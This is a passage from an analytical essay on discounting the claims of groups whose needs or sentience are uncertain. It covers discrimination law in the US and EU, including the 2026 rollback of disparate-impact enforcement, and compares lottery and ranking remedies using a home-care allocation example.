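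People sometimes give less weight to those who are better off, such as future generations who may be richer, but research animals are worse off than humans. It can also be efficient for each family or nation to look after its own members, but research animals cannot look after one another. Some may object that caring equally for so many animals would demand too much, but Sebo answers that laboratories could stop breeding them. Shared history can create special duties, but a history of harming research animals is a reason to give them more weight. Even if humans may help one another first, it does not follow that they may harm animals for human benefit.

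Sebo finds doubt about sentience a more plausible reason for a discount, at least for some invertebrates. But it doesn't support Brody's argument, which assumes that research animals have moral status, and the evidence that vertebrates are sentient is strong. Consistency also requires discounting uncertain benefits to humans. Suppose a mouse has a 95% chance of being sentient, and an experiment is certain to injure it but has a 20% chance of helping a patient. A consistent discount would multiply the mouse's interest by 0.95 and the patient's by only 0.2.

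If scientists proved that crabs were sentient, a 90% discount for doubt would disappear, but a 90% discount for being a different species would remain. The distinction matters when a system combines several discounts. If a system multiplies a crab's interests by 0.1 for doubt and by 0.5 because crabs are not human, the resulting weight is 0.05, and further research could raise it only to 0.5. If the system reported only the 0.05, readers could mistake a figure that includes a moral judgement for a purely scientific estimate.

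### Whether a being that may feel nothing can be treated unfairly

Crabs have no claims in Broome's sense if they feel nothing, but if they are sentient, a crab's claim to relief from pain may be as strong as a person's. A 10% chance of a strong claim therefore differs from a certain but weak claim, even if both have the same expected value.

Steuwer's view that complaints depend on the facts, not on what anyone knows, fits this case well. A system that passes crabs over in a hundred contests gives them a hundred real complaints if they are sentient and none if they are not. If the chance that they are sentient is 10%, the system's operator can say only that there is a 10% chance of having treated the same group unfairly every time. Anyone who thinks repetition makes the unfairness worse should count that extra wrong too, at 10% of its weight.

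*A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals with Uncertain Sentience* argues that animals whose sentience is uncertain make claims on people's character, because a decent person notices them and takes care over how they might be affected. This reason for caution applies whether or not the animals have a complaint. It explains what is wrong with an operator who never asks whether crabs feel pain, but it is less help to one who has asked, is still unsure and has a single dose to allocate.

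A weighted lottery would give the animal some chance of that dose. With weights of 1 and 0.1, the human would get it in about 91% of draws and the animal in 9%. The expected benefit would fall from 10 points to about 9.2. But these odds are wrong whether or not the animal is sentient. If it is sentient and its claim is equal, a fair draw would be 50–50. If it is not sentient, the human has a 9% chance of losing the medicine to a being that cannot benefit. The case of the B applicant in home care is different because that person certainly has an interest in the place.

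Lotteries also work poorly with many entrants. If a thousand such animals each got a chance of the dose in proportion to their weight, the human's chance would fall to about 1%. Including AI systems would be harder still, since an operator could add entrants by running more copies of a program. And without a threshold such as Sebo's, the lottery would have to include even rocks, because some philosophers think all matter is conscious to some degree.

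A lottery makes more sense between two members of the same uncertain group. If there is one dose and two crabs need it equally, a coin toss treats them fairly if crabs are sentient, and nobody loses anything if they are not.

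## How the law treats group-based discounts

Discrimination law protects people, not animals or computer programs, and it covers only disadvantages linked to protected characteristics such as race, sex and disability. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule disproportionately burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. An agency that lowers its estimate for an applicant because of the applicant's group risks a disparate treatment claim. An agency that doesn't consider group membership but uses a form that works badly for some applicants would normally face only a disparate impact claim.

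### Pensions priced by sex

Women live longer than men on average, so a fixed monthly pension for life costs more to provide for the average woman. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power therefore took 14.84% more from women's pay than from men's to fund equal monthly pensions. Although nobody disputed the life expectancies, the US Supreme Court held in the Manhart case (1978) that the higher charge broke Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination at work. The Court reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, and that many women die younger than the average man, so they paid extra throughout their careers for a longer retirement they never had.

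In Norris (1983), the discount applied to pension payments. Arizona let its employees save for retirement through private insurers, which paid women smaller monthly pensions than men who had contributed the same amounts. The Court held that this was also unlawful, even though the insurers had set the terms.

Suppose a man and a woman each retire with $180,000, and men live another 15 years on average and women another 18. Ignoring interest, rates based on sex pay the man $12,000 a year and the woman $10,000. On average, each sex gets back what it paid in. But if both die after ten years, he has received $120,000 and she has received $100,000. A single rate would pay everyone about $10,900 a year if there were equal numbers of men and women.

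A single rate also means men, on average, subsidise women. The Court accepted this and pointed out that insurance often works this way, as when healthy employees help pay for the care of less healthy ones. But in both cases it refused to make pension funds repay past differences.

Under these rulings, an accurate discount can be unlawful the first time an employer applies it. A woman in Los Angeles did not have to show that the department had undervalued her repeatedly, or that women were disadvantaged elsewhere. If the home-care agency were an employer ranking job applicants, and groups A and B were men and women, it could not defend its 1.6-point gap by proving its probabilities correct.

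### Insurance premiums in the European Union

A 2004 EU directive required insurers to charge men and women equal premiums but let member states keep differences that accurate statistics supported. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged the exception, and in March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down, effective December 21, 2012.

The ruling rests on narrower reasoning than Manhart. EU legislators had aimed for equal premiums for men and women but allowed an exception with no end date. The Court held that the exception contradicted that aim and the guarantees of equality in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It did not decide whether premiums based on sex would be wrong if legislators had never adopted that aim.

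Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the Court, had gone further. She argued that habits and circumstances explain much of the difference in risk, and that insurers use sex because it is easy to record, which does not justify the practice. She compared it with basing premiums on race, which EU law would forbid whatever the statistics showed. Her argument also applies to an agency that discounts everyone who fills in a form in a certain language because assessing them properly would take longer.

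### What it means to treat people as individuals

The Manhart ruling replaces separate pension averages for men and women with one average for everyone. The ruling seems to demand that each person be treated as an individual, but a single rate doesn't do that either, because nobody knows at retirement how long a particular woman will live.

In a 2003 defence of generalisation, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that nearly all decisions rely on generalisations, including those that seem to be about one person. An assessor who visits an applicant, sees a dirty kitchen and infers that the person needs help is relying on a generalisation about dirty kitchens. Schauer still thought there could be good reasons not to use race or sex, even when they are predictive. People tend to give these characteristics more weight than the evidence supports, and using them can deepen a group's separation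 from everyone else.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that treating people as individuals means considering all the relevant information that is reasonably available, which can include statistics about their group. By this standard, the home-care agency treats B applicants as individuals when it combines their answers with the fact that its form is only 70% accurate for their group. It does not if it could easily get better answers but doesn't try. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve similarly conclude that a decision-maker should find out the facts when doing so is free.

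The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson connects individuality to autonomy. He argues that a decision-maker should give reasonable weight to evidence of how people have shaped their own lives, and should not treat their choices as if group membership had settled them. This is a strong objection to an employer who ignores an applicant's record in favour of a stereotype. It is weaker against a pension fund or a home-care agency, because people do not choose their life expectancy or how frail they become.

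None of these views implies that using an accurate group average is always disrespectful. Schauer's comes closest to explaining the pension cases, because it depends on which characteristic the decision-maker uses. Legislators have put sex and race on protected lists largely because people so often used them against the same groups. If that is right, legislators took repetition into account when they drew up the lists, so the victim of a single discount does not have to prove that it was repeated.

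### Disability and the value of extra years of life

Health insurers and governments often compare treatments in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Each year of life is scored from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). Suppose a treatment would give ten more years each to a person in full health and a person whose disability lowers the score to 0.6. The first person would gain 10 QALYs and the second 6, so a system that ranks by QALYs would treat the person without the disability first every time. The National Council on Disability, a US federal agency, objects that QALYs undervalue treatments that extend the lives of people with chronic conditions.

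This discount would remain even if everyone knew exactly how long both people would live, because it is based on a judgement about how good a year with a disability is. That judgement may be inaccurate, because people with disabilities often rate their own lives more highly than others expect.

Oregon faced this problem when it tried to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to more residents by covering fewer treatments. The state ranked 709 pairs of conditions and treatments, partly using a telephone survey in which residents rated how bad various symptoms and limitations would be. In August 1992, the federal government rejected the plan. It objected that the plan violated the Americans with Disabilities Act because the survey ratings reflected an assumption that a life with a disability is worth less. Oregon stopped using the ratings, and the next administration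 approved a revised plan in 1993.

Congress later applied a similar principle to drug prices in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. The act bars Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled people, from treating extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending someone else's when it negotiates prices. Some analysts therefore count every added year of life equally, whatever the patient's health.

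A broader 2024 regulation covers any organisation that receives money from the Department of Health and Human Services. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024) forbids these organisations to use "any measure, assessment, or tool that discounts the value of life extension" because of disability, if the effect is "to deny or afford an unequal opportunity" to qualified disabled people. The ban applies to eligibility, referral, and the provision or withdrawal of any aid, benefit or service. It also covers tools that an organisation uses through a contractor, such as a software company.

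The text makes no exception for accurate discounts or for discounts based on uncertainty. If a hospital's model counted ten extra years for a disabled patient as six because of uncertainty about how much the patient would enjoy them, that would seem to break the rule. A well-founded estimate that the patient would live only six more years is different, because it concerns the number of years and not their value. The rule covers only life extension. Most of the benefit from home care is comfort, safety and independence, so anyone challenging a tool that undervalued those for disabled people would have to rely on the more general ban on disability discrimination.

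The provision on value assessment appears to still be in force in December 2026, although courts and officials have removed other parts of the same regulation. On September 23, 2026, a federal court in Texas struck out the requirements to provide services in the most integrated setting (in the community where possible). LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026) does not list the value assessment provision among those struck out. The National Health Law Program's *Statement of National Disability Organizations on the Department of Justice’s Proposed Resolution* (2026) had described the settlement behind that order as leaving the rest of the 2024 rule unchanged. The department has since released another amendment. The National Women's Law Center's *NWLC on Trump-Vance Administration’s Final HHS Rule Weakening Disability Nondiscrimination Protections*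 (2026) says this amendment weakens protection for people with gender dysphoria.

### A neutral test that measures one group badly

A test can ignore group membership and still exclude one group more often. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), a power company required a high-school diploma and a pass in a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded more Black workers than white workers, and neither was closely related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that Title VII forbade them even if the company had not intended to discriminate. Congress added this rule, known as disparate impact, to the statute in 1991.

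The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department office that gives legal advice to the executive branch, sets out the three steps of a claim:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
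3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

Suppose an employer's hiring test is as reliable as the home-care form with finer scores, 0.8 for group A and 0.4 for group B, but A and B are now ethnic groups of equal size. The employer's model has no record of who belongs to which group, but it has learned to give less weight to answers in B's first language. Federal guidelines from 1978 offer a rule of thumb for the first step. Under this four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of disparate impact.

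| Share of applicants hired | A hired | B hired | B's rate as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 13.8% | 6.2% | 45% |
| 1% | 1.84% | 0.16% | 9% |

The employer meets the four-fifths rule as long as it hires more than about 29% of applicants. If it hires a smaller share, the same test and the same applicants produce evidence of disparate impact. So B applicants can use the rule only when jobs are scarce enough. Unlike the pension cases, this kind of claim also depends on a pattern, so the employer must have made enough decisions for the hiring rates to be meaningful.

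At the second step, the guidelines generally call for a validation study, which shows statistically that a test predicts performance. The employer would probably succeed, because test scores have a correlation with true ability of 0.89 in group A and 0.63 in group B, both high for a hiring test. The guidelines also describe an unfair test as one on which one group typically scores lower without doing the job any worse. That description doesn't cover the problem here, because both groups have the same average score.

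In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, argues that the lasting legal question about any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. She also warns that AI tools often rely on data that do not represent all workers well. Her question is useful for challenging the diploma requirement in Griggs, but less so for challenging a test that measures the right ability in both groups, though more accurately in one.

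Group B has its best chance at the third step. If a translated test had a reliability of 0.8 for B as well, the employer would hire 10% of each group, and the average ability of the people hired would rise from 1.37 to 1.57 standard deviations above the mean. The translated test would have less disparate impact and select more able people, so the dispute would be about whether it costs too much.

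### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact when they enforce discrimination laws. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) quotes the order's aim of ending disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so agencies have changed their own regulations and guidance instead.

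The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) made one of the largest changes, to the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977, that regulation had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit, modelled on Griggs. The CFPB reversed this position in a new rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. The rule still covers neutral criteria that stand in for a protected characteristic, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to help or harm people because of that characteristic. A credit score that is simply less reliable for one ethnic group would therefore be lawful, since nobody intends the errors.

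The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, DC, on May 27, 2026. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) points out that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics, a phrase the Supreme Court also used in Griggs. It adds that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. The CFPB answers that the best reading of the text does not include disparate impact, and that it therefore did not need to consider the Act's purpose.

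Two of the plaintiffs are companies that test lenders' models for discrimination, and they say the rule has already lost them work. If lenders test less, unequal reliability will be harder to discover as well as to challenge. Two more organisations sued in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026 (NCLC, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

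For employment, the main change came on June 9, 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional. It argued that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race, and that the government may not push them to do so. In its view, unequal results matter only as evidence of probable intentional discrimination.

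The opinion would make each of the three steps harder for B applicants. They would have to prove that the test itself, not an outside factor, caused the gap. The employer would need only a rational business purpose, and aptitude tests would be presumed to be job-related. An alternative would have to be equally effective in cost as well as accuracy, so an employer could reject the translated test because translation is expensive, or even because the cost is reasonably disputed. Employers would almost never be liable for an unintentionally unreliable test.

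This reading is hard to reconcile with Griggs, where the company lost even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel acknowledges that finding but replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs by race. Supreme Court decisions do support the Office's worry about employers who hire by race. In a 2015 housing case, the Court warned that disparate-impact claims without proper limits could lead to racial quotas.

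Other agencies made further changes after June:

- On July 23, the Education Department removed disparate impact from its rules on race and national origin in schools that receive federal money. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the change took effect at once, without public comment.
- Also in July, the administration moved to end the yearly reports on workforce demographics that tens of thousands of employers send to the EEOC, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Without such data, it is harder to prove that a test has unequal effects.
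- In October, the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, as reported in Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.
- On October 29, the EEOC announced that it had revoked its guidance on using criminal records in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*. That guidance had warned employers that screening out people with records could have unequal effects by race.

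### What remains in December 2026

Workers can still sue their employers for disparate impact because Title VII still contains the provisions that Congress added in 1991, which only Congress or the courts can remove. A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* said the Justice Department's June opinion changed the government's position, not the statute. But the EEOC has decided to stop investigating disparate-impact complaints, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, so workers must find their own lawyers and statistics.

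The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, and a federal agency cannot overrule that decision. Older workers can still bring disparate impact claims under a separate age discrimination law, which the June opinion does not address.

A US version of the home-care agency would face weaker rules, because Title VII covers only employment. If the agency received federal money, Title VI of the same Act would forbid it to discriminate by race, colour or national origin. But in 2001, in a case about Alabama's decision to offer its driving test only in English, the Supreme Court held that individuals cannot sue to enforce the disparate-impact regulations under Title VI. People whose language an agency handles badly therefore depend on the federal government to enforce such regulations. The Justice Department withdrew its disparate-impact regulations in December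 2025, and the Education Department withdrew its own several months later.

Some states, by contrast, are applying disparate impact rules to AI. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in hiring and other employment decisions if that use has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. In 2025, California adopted regulations that apply its employment discrimination law, including disparate impact, to automated decision systems. These laws do not depend on federal agencies, although the April 2025 order directed the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact.

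### EU equality law and the AI Act

Under EU law, a neutral rule that puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage is unlawful indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. Necessity is a much stricter test than the rational purpose the Office of Legal Counsel would accept. If the agency could translate its form at a reasonable price, it would have trouble showing that it needed to rely on the old one.

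The EU's directive against discrimination by race or ethnic origin covers health care, housing and social protection as well as jobs, so it could apply to home care. The EU directive against discrimination by age, disability or religion covers only work, though member states often go further.

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for the people who build and use AI systems. It classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care. The builders of such systems must use sufficiently representative data and check for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Their instructions to users must include, where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups. The home-care agency would learn from these instructions that its model was 90% accurate for A and 70% accurate for B. The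 Act does not require the two figures to be equal, and it leaves equality law to determine whether the difference is unlawful.

The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them. Under the proposal, the duties would apply to systems that decide on benefits by December 2, 2027 at the latest. EU legislators took up the proposal in 2026. The Act excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. A points system like the one that sets priority for home care in Australia would probably fall outside it, even though such a system can measure some groups as badly as an AI system can.

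### When a correction counts as discrimination

US law largely forbids employers from adjusting scores in hiring to correct the gap between A and B. In the 1980s, government employment offices reported scores on a common aptitude test as percentiles within each racial group, so a Black applicant and a white applicant with the same reported score could have answered different numbers of questions correctly. Congress banned the practice in 1991. Employers may not adjust test scores, or use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

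The ban also applies to adjustments that make estimates more accurate. An employer would be adjusting scores by group if it used each applicant's ethnic group to correct for noise, or if it selected the top 10% of each group. That leaves raw scores, which in the earlier comparison gave selection rates of 13.8% for B and 6.2% for A. A applicants could then claim disparate impact, because their rate is only 45% of B's. The Office of Legal Counsel maintains that majority groups can bring such claims, as minorities can.

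The Supreme Court considered a different kind of correction in Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). New Haven threw out the results of its fire department's promotion exams because white candidates had done much better than others and the city feared that Black firefighters would sue. A group of mostly white firefighters sued instead and won. The Court held that an employer may take such a step only if it has a strong basis in evidence for thinking that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case.

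That basis becomes harder to establish as disparate-impact claims become harder to win. An employer that adjusts its results by race can expect a disparate-treatment claim, while one that leaves them alone faces less and less legal risk. It is safer to improve the test before anyone takes it. In Ricci, the Court said that employers may consider how to design a test to give everyone a fair opportunity. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. An employer that translates a test to measure people more accurately has a good defense, but one that does so to reach a target share of hires may not.

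Credit law once gave lenders more freedom. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act expressly allows special-purpose programmes that meet particular social needs, such as lending to minority-owned businesses. The CFPB withdrew its guidance on these programmes in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026). The new credit rule also stops for-profit lenders from defining such programmes by certain protected characteristics, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

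The EU and Australia allow more race-conscious corrections than the United States does. EU law lets member states adopt specific measures to prevent or make up for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin, and Australia's Racial Discrimination Act permits special measures for groups that need them. The priority point that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander applicants receive in Australian home care is one such measure. A federally funded US agency that awarded a similar point by race would probably face a legal challenge.

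### Groups that no law lists

A system can discount a group every time without breaking any of these laws if none of them lists the trait that defines the group. Title VII lists race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act adds marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of certain consumer rights. Neither lists language, so speakers of group B's language would have to show that a discount on their answers is in effect a discount based on national origin. The untested candidates in the earlier medical trial example would have no similar argument if they shared only a lack of health insurance.

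The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a broader, open-ended list of protected characteristics that includes language and property, but it binds member states only when they are implementing EU law. None of these laws helps a person whom every employer rejects because the employers all use the same software, unless the rejections are connected to a protected characteristic. Under Broome's theory or Frick's, discussed in earlier sections, a person whom a ranking gives no chance has the same moral complaint whether or not the law recognises the group.

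Legislators have extended the lists of protected characteristics. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covered only sex and marital status when Congress passed it in 1974. Congress added race, religion, age and other characteristics two years later.

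## What can be done about the discount, and at what cost

An agency that wants to correct a group discount can hold a lottery, balance its choices between groups, improve its evidence or compensate people for past decisions. These remedies help different people, and some raise group B's share of the places without helping the applicants in group B who need one most.

### Giving places by the chance of deserving them

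Broome's case for giving weaker claims a chance does not include a way to set the odds when nobody knows how strong the claims are. Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, base the odds on the evidence. They think that if one person is 60% likely to have the stronger claim, a fair policy should favour that person 60% of the time.

Suppose the home-care form has marked one A applicant and one B applicant as high need, and there is only one place. There is a 27% chance that only the A applicant really has high need, a 7% chance that only the B applicant does, and a 66% chance that their needs are equal. If a coin toss decides the ties, the A applicant should get the place 60% of the time and the B applicant 40%. The expected benefit is then about 8.6 points, compared with 9.2 if the A applicant always gets the place.

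With many applicants, an algorithm can use Thompson sampling. It randomly draws a level of need for each applicant from the range the evidence supports, then ranks everyone by these draws. Someone with a 15% chance of being among the 100 neediest applicants gets one of 100 places 15% of the time. Policymakers can also set a lower standard. If they require only half of that chance for each applicant, the agency can follow the plain ranking half the time and sample the other half. Singh and colleagues also give a method for finding the rule that meets a chosen standard with the smallest loss of benefit.

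They tested sampling on film ratings and in a live system. In the first test, they ranked sets of 40 films using a tenth of the ratings in a public dataset. Sampling reduced the rankings' usefulness by less than 1 percentage point compared with plain ranking, and by at most 2 points when they varied the conditions. They then built a system that recommended papers to attendees of a computer science conference in 2020. Of the 461 people who used it, 248 got rankings from the sampling method. Sampling roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure, and both groups of users looked at about the same number of pages. The users who got sampled rankings read 28% fewer abstracts on average. This difference was not statistically significant, but with so few users the test could have missed a fairly large loss of usefulness.

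The loss is much greater in the home-care example with finer scores and places for 10% of applicants. Sampling adds the remaining uncertainty (a variance of 1 − r) back to the estimates (a variance of r), so the draws vary equally in both groups, and 10% of each group get places. But the average need of the people selected falls from 1.37 to 1.05. An applicant from group B with a true need of 2 now has a 30% chance of a place, down from 36% under the plain ranking. Sampling adds the most randomness where the evidence is weakest, so many of B's extra places go to people with less need.

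The lottery gives the agency a stronger reason to improve its form. If B's reliability rose from 0.4 to 0.8, the average need of the people selected would rise by 0.35 under the lottery but only 0.20 under the plain ranking. Singh and colleagues describe a job website that can recommend one proven candidate from the majority. Somebody in the minority is slightly better, but the website can't tell who. Ignoring the minority makes its recommendations only slightly worse. If it had to give each minority candidate a fair chance, it would usually recommend the wrong person until it learned more. Singh and colleagues leave open whether fairness always increases the incentive to learn.

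Singh and colleagues' rule also ignores how much stronger one claim might be than another. If one applicant has a 1% chance of gaining 1,000 points and another is certain to gain 1 point, the first has ten times the expected benefit but gets the place only 1% of the time. Singh and colleagues reply that an organisation that values rare, large gains should include them in its definition of merit.

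### Limiting the lottery to close cases

Jain and colleagues extend Broome's weighted lottery to several places by drawing winners one at a time. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that such a lottery could be very unfair, because someone who would lose only a finger without a medicine might win it over someone who would die without it.

To meet this objection, Jain and colleagues propose a partial lottery. If an agency has 100 places, the 50 people with the strongest claims get one automatically, and the next 100 enter a lottery for the other 50. They tested this on Swiss records of 78,294 unemployed people who had received no job-search help or training, of whom 44% stayed unemployed for at least a year. They tried to select the quarter most likely to stay unemployed that long. When they selected the people with the highest predicted risk, about 63% of those selected stayed unemployed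 for at least a year. The partial lottery lowered this share by 0.8 percentage points.

Another version uses disagreement between models. The researchers trained 11 models on random halves of the training data. People whom all 11 selected got a place, and people whom only some selected entered a lottery, with better odds the more models had selected them. For one type of model, this method allocated about a third of the places by lottery and reduced the success rate by 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 points for a lottery of the same size among people near the cutoff.

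These lotteries can also reduce repeated exclusion. In a simulation with at least three decision-makers, a partial lottery cut by more than 20% the share of people whom every decision-maker refused, while lowering the expected benefit by about 2%.

However, they do little for group B. Suppose the home-care agency gives half its places to the applicants with the highest estimates and fills the rest by an equal-chance draw among the next 10% of applicants. B's selection rate rises only from 6.2% to about 6.5%, because few B applicants have estimates near the cutoff. The version based on disagreement between models would not help much either. Disagreement shows how much a prediction depends on the particular training cases, but it cannot recover information the form never collected.

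### Choosing when only a range is known

Research funders already use lotteries, including the Health Research Council of New Zealand since 2013 and the Swiss National Science Foundation since 2019. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) proves that a lottery cannot increase the expected benefit if the funder trusts its own probabilities. A lottery's expected benefit is an average over the selections it might make, so it cannot exceed the expected benefit of the best selection.

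One argument for lotteries, suggested by Jain and colleagues, is that the benefit an agency seems to lose by randomising may not be real, because its estimates are uncertain. But if the agency's probabilities already reflect that uncertainty, the expected loss is real. An agency that holds a lottery must either distrust its probabilities or accept the loss for the sake of fairness.

Goldberg and colleagues designed MERIT for funders who cannot assign probabilities. The funder gives each proposal a range of possible quality, such as from its lowest to its highest review score. If two ranges overlap, either proposal might be better. MERIT sets each proposal's odds of selection to maximise the average number of top proposals selected under the least favourable ordering that the ranges allow.

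Suppose there is one home-care place. An A applicant would gain between 8 and 10 points from it and a B applicant between 3 and 9. If the agency simply chooses one of them, it may choose the one who would gain less. MERIT uses a coin toss instead, so whichever applicant would gain more has a 50% chance of getting the place. This can help a group whose needs are hard to measure. But if the B applicant's range ended at 7.9 instead of 9, B would get no chance, which is the kind of sudden drop that Broome's argument counts against. MERIT also ignores how much the ranges overlap, so the result depends heavily on where the agency sets their limits.

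In simulated grant reviews with realistic reviewer errors, MERIT selected about as many of the best proposals as the Swiss method. When Goldberg and colleagues assumed the least favourable ordering, which MERIT was designed for, it selected up to 19 percentage points more of them. Under both methods, offering more grants can lower some proposals' chances. With the Swiss method and real data from 2020, increasing the number of grants from 89 to 90 lowered some proposals' chances from 75% to about 52%. A modified version of MERIT avoids such drops, but its worst-case guarantee may be weaker.

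### Selecting the same share of qualified people

Rastogi and Joachims' method, Equal-Opportunity Ranking, selects the same expected fraction of the qualified people in each group. It keeps the order within each group to preserve the information in the ranking. At each step, it compares the next person from each group and adds the one who would leave the two fractions closest together.

In their medical-trial example, each group has an expected four eligible people. The best tested candidate has a 90% chance of being eligible, and the best untested candidate has a 60% chance. Choosing the tested candidate first would cover 22.5% of that group's expected eligible people, while choosing the untested candidate first would cover 15% of the other group's. The method starts with the untested candidate because this leaves a smaller gap between the groups, and then alternates between them. The first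 four people chosen include an expected 1.8 eligible people from the tested group and 1.2 from the untested group, or 3.0 in total, compared with 3.3 under plain ranking.

The main drawback is extra work for the people who review the candidates. In the earlier college example, staff would have to read about 1,300 applications instead of 556 to fill the 500 places. In simulations where predictions were much less informative for one group than for the other, the method was about 14% less effective than plain ranking, measured by how far each improved on a random order. When predictions were informative for both groups, the method and plain ranking were almost equally effective.

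Rastogi and Joachims also tested the method on 2018 US census data from Alabama and New York, treating people as qualified if their income was above $50,000. It kept the fractions almost equal between Black and white people in Alabama and among four racial groups in New York, even though the model had to estimate the probabilities. Finally, they used it to audit Amazon's search results and found that the rankings seemed to favour Amazon's own brands at some positions. This does not prove that the rankings were unfair, because they had to estimate relevance with a separate model that used product titles, while Amazon may have used other information, such as customer ratings.

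Suppose the home care agency counts applicants as qualified if their true need is in the top 10%. Under the plain ranking, about 80% of the qualified A applicants and 29% of the qualified B applicants get places. Under Equal-Opportunity Ranking, about half of the qualified applicants in each group would get places. The share of all qualified applicants who get a place would fall only from about 55% to 50%.

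The method relies on accurate probabilities within each group. Rastogi and Joachims also assume that human reviewers never make mistakes, and they note that their method does not make results fairer within a group. A qualified B applicant whose form doesn't show their need still ranks below other B applicants. Because the method uses group membership, a US employer could rarely use it for racial groups.

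### Measuring the group better

All of these rules are meant to make better or fairer use of the evidence the agency already has. The table compares them with a better form, which raises B's reliability from 0.4 to 0.8. There are places for 10% of applicants, and the last two columns show the chance of a place for someone with a true need of 2.

| Rule | A selected | B selected | Average need of those selected | Chance for A, need of 2 | Chance for B, need of 2 |
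|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ranking | 13.8% | 6.2% | 1.37 | 94% | 36% |
| Partial lottery | 13.5% | 6.5% | 1.31 | 89% | 34% |
| Thompson sampling | 10% | 10% | 1.05 | 70% | 30% |
| Equal-Opportunity Ranking | 6.3% | 13.7% | 1.25 | 72% | 59% |
| Plain ranking, better form for B | 10% | 10% | 1.57 | 87% | 87% |

The better form is the only remedy that increases the average need of the people selected, and it helps high-need B applicants the most. The table does not include the cost of developing the form. Writing and testing it also takes time, and people keep applying meanwhile.

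### Choosing people in order to learn about them

If the agency is unsure about a group because it has seen few of its members, it can learn by selecting more of them. One method is to add an upper-confidence bonus to each person's score:

score = estimate + α × bonus

The bonus is larger when the estimate is less certain, and α sets how much weight it gets. In a simple version, each group's score is the top of the 95% confidence range for its hiring rate. If a firm has hired 120 of the 400 A applicants it has interviewed (30%) and 6 of the 24 B applicants (25%), the scores are about 34% for A and 42% for B, so the firm interviews a B applicant next. If it interviews 400 B applicants and still hires only 25%, B's score falls to about 29%, and A applicants come first again. The bonus shrinks as the firm learns, so in the long run B applicants keep their priority only if their hiring rate is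 high enough.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested a version of this method on 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Their version gave a larger bonus to people whose education, work history and demographics were unusual in the existing data. The company interviewed about 5% of applicants and hired about 10% of those it interviewed. The researchers trained their models on applications from 2016 and 2017, then had them choose whom to interview from January 2018 to April 2019.

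| Who chose the interviews | Black and Hispanic share of interviews | Share of interviewed applicants hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
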